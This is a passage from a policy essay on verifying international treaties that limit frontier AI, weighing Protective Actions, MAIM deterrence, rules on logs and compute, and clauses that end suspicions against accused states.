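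Scher and colleagues answer Ikle's question with "Protective Actions". If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, a member state may take necessary and proportionate steps to prevent it. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in emergencies, the state must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

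The drafters argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to restrict its use. But the treaty requires less proof for an air strike than for sanctions, when it should require more. The council must determine that a violation occurred before it can call for sanctions, whereas a single state can launch a strike once it decides for itself that the evidence is credible. If one alarm in the running example counted as credible evidence, three in four strikes would hit compliant states. The council could review the strike and punish the attacker, but it could not undo the damage.

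Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for disputes will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it. A stricter draft could at least require two independent kinds of evidence before any use of force.

The draft also requires an action to end if the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased. This could leave the accused state trying to prove a negative while under attack. The action must also end if the state surrenders or destroys the chips involved. Inspectors can verify that, so a compliant state has a way to stop the attack, though giving up the chips would be a heavy loss.

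*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives much less weight to force. It assumes that no signatory could switch off another's AI, so a violator would suffer mainly through damage to its reputation. If so, detecting a violation achieves little unless other governments believe the finding.

Finke mainly discusses how the limits themselves should end. Of the treaties Finke surveyed, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, none specified when the whole agreement would have served its purpose and could end. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

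This puts the burden on governments that want the limits to continue, since extending them requires agreement. Scher and colleagues put it on governments that want to loosen the limits, because their draft has no end date and loosening it requires consensus on the council.

A suspected state might leave, as North Korea announced it would in 1993. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country withdrew.

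### Acting on suspicion without a treaty

States could also sabotage each other's AI projects without a treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. The state making an accusation would also decide whether it was true and carry out the attack.

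According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes that states can see enough of a rival's AI work. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Arnold adds that progress may come too suddenly for spies to report in time and that many laboratories may share the work. Spying can also provoke a rival, especially if it looks like an attempt to steal the technology.

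Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of poor visibility. Suppose that 20 of 100 rival projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 60% of those and 30% of the rest. They would flag 12 dangerous projects and 24 harmless ones, so if every flagged project were sabotaged, two thirds of the sabotage would be a mistake. Deterrence would also weaken, because a state that held back would still face a 30% chance of attack.

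The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a different problem. A state whose AI programme is sabotaged loses about what it would lose by stopping voluntarily, so it may have little to lose by continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A frightened government might attack even without MAIM, and their proposal would give it smaller steps to take first, along with talks about red lines and ways to verify what rivals are doing. A state that still chose to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that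 threshold.

MAIM's defenders are right that the alternative to it may be unplanned attacks rather than a well-verified treaty. But the measures they propose to improve visibility are much the same as those a treaty would contain. Vague red lines are also better at deterring aggressors than at guiding compliant states, which cannot tell what is safe to build or what evidence would clear them.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, uses limits that inspectors can check, such as 16 unmonitored chips. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a co-author of the RAND critique, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war.

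Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three steps, with China as the state that feels threatened. China must expect American superintelligence to disempower it (70% likely, in Delaney's estimate), respond with sabotage that causes a serious delay (60%), and see the United States back down (60%). Together these give about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage delays AI development by at least six months. Whether the arrangement then lasted would depend on verification. Delaney also notes that supporters of MAIM might, oddly, want AI companies to avoid the strongest computer security so that rivals can see what the companies are doing.

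Governments could also reduce the damage that a rival's AI might do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A more resilient country loses less from a violation it misses, so it can demand better evidence before it attacks.

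### Different rules for different subjects

A treaty can use all three default rules if it applies each to the facts it suits. Inspectors can count chips, so a state's declaration can stand until someone disproves it. Inspectors can only estimate the size of a training run, so a limit on size needs an uncertainty band. The treaty can presume against a state that fails to produce required logs, because compliant states can usually produce them.

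| Subject | Default rule | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The declaration stands | Inspect the site |
| Required logs | A missing log counts against the state | Switch off the chips concerned |
| Size of a training run | No violation inside the band | Ask questions and measure again |
| A model's capability | No violation without a score above the limit | Test further and monitor |

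Suppose the treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and a state declares a run of 9 × 10^23. Inspectors estimate 1.1 × 10^24, using a method that is nearly always within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. The action line is then about 1.25 × 10^24, so the inspectors ask for an explanation but make no accusation.

They also find that 400 chips like Nvidia's H100 have no logs for the same 90 days. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a separate forbidden run. The state now has to show what the chips were doing, perhaps with electricity records and backups of their work. If the resulting model fails a test of the forbidden capability, that is weak evidence of compliance, and the state must still explain the missing logs.

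Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for data centres. When the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Like paragraph 19 of the nuclear safeguards agreements, this rule depends only on whether inspectors can verify compliance, but its consequence is milder and reversible. A compliant state loses computing time without being declared a violator. If inspectors had no reliable methods at first, though, the rule could shut down most of the world's AI data centres, and a rival might find fault with the methods in order to cause a shutdown.

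A state that carried out a forbidden run might delete its logs because it would rather face a shutdown than proof of a violation. The treaty could reduce that temptation by treating repeated or very large gaps in the logs as seriously as the runs they could hide. An honest state that suffered several computer failures would then face an undeserved penalty, so it should be able to rebut the presumption against it with evidence of the failures.

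### Clauses that end a suspicion

Any permanent member of the Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place. Under an expiry clause, an open suspicion would instead lapse after a set period, such as two years, unless the accuser persuaded the judging body to renew it.

The objection is that a violator could wait for the suspicion to lapse. Finke similarly criticizes fixed time limits on a whole treaty because, although easy to verify, they give little indication of whether the danger has passed and let developers prepare for the end date. Two years without an inspection are hardly evidence of compliance. A better clause would make expiry depend on a set number of clean results from different kinds of inspection, and would pause the time limit while the state refused access. If the inspecting party chose not to inspect, the suspicion should still lapse, since the state could do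 nothing more to clear itself.

A second clause would let the accuser reopen a closed case only with fresh evidence. Without this clause, a rival could repeat the same allegation every year. The arithmetic supports giving a cleared state some protection. After three independent clean results, a new alarm raises the probability of a violation from 0.5% to only 2.7%, which justifies a question and renewed monitoring. Even three new alarms would raise it only to 50%.

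But if the earlier inspections shared a blind spot, they did less to clear the state than it seemed. Evidence from a method that covers that blind spot should therefore count for more than another alarm of the old kind. What counts as "fresh" evidence is also less clear with AI. When someone finds a better way to use an old model, its score may rise above the limit although the state has done nothing new. The treaty could let inspectors reassess what the model can do without reopening the question of whether the state lied. If accusers have fresh evidence that they can't reveal publicly, they could show it confidentially to the judging body. Finke warns that someone could stage AI incidents to keep a treaty in force, and a rival could similarly fabricate evidence to revive a suspicion.

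A published finding would let other governments know how the inquiry ended. Ifft thinks international bodies should be careful about certifying that a state complies, because they may have missed the right site or failed to interview the right people. They can still act as a "witness for the defense" by reporting that they found no evidence of a particular violation. For AI, inspectors might report that they examined the logs of 400 named chips and found no forbidden training run, without claiming that the state has none anywhere.

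The public may read even that as proof of innocence. The IAEA's reports on Iraq before 1991 were misleading in this way. The finding should therefore list what inspectors did not check. That list could help a cheat choose where to hide things and might expose secrets about the sites inspectors did visit. The judging body could give governments the full list and publish a shorter one.

The accuser may also reject the finding, as a government can under any of these clauses. It would then have more trouble persuading other countries to join its sanctions, because they could read what the inspectors had found.
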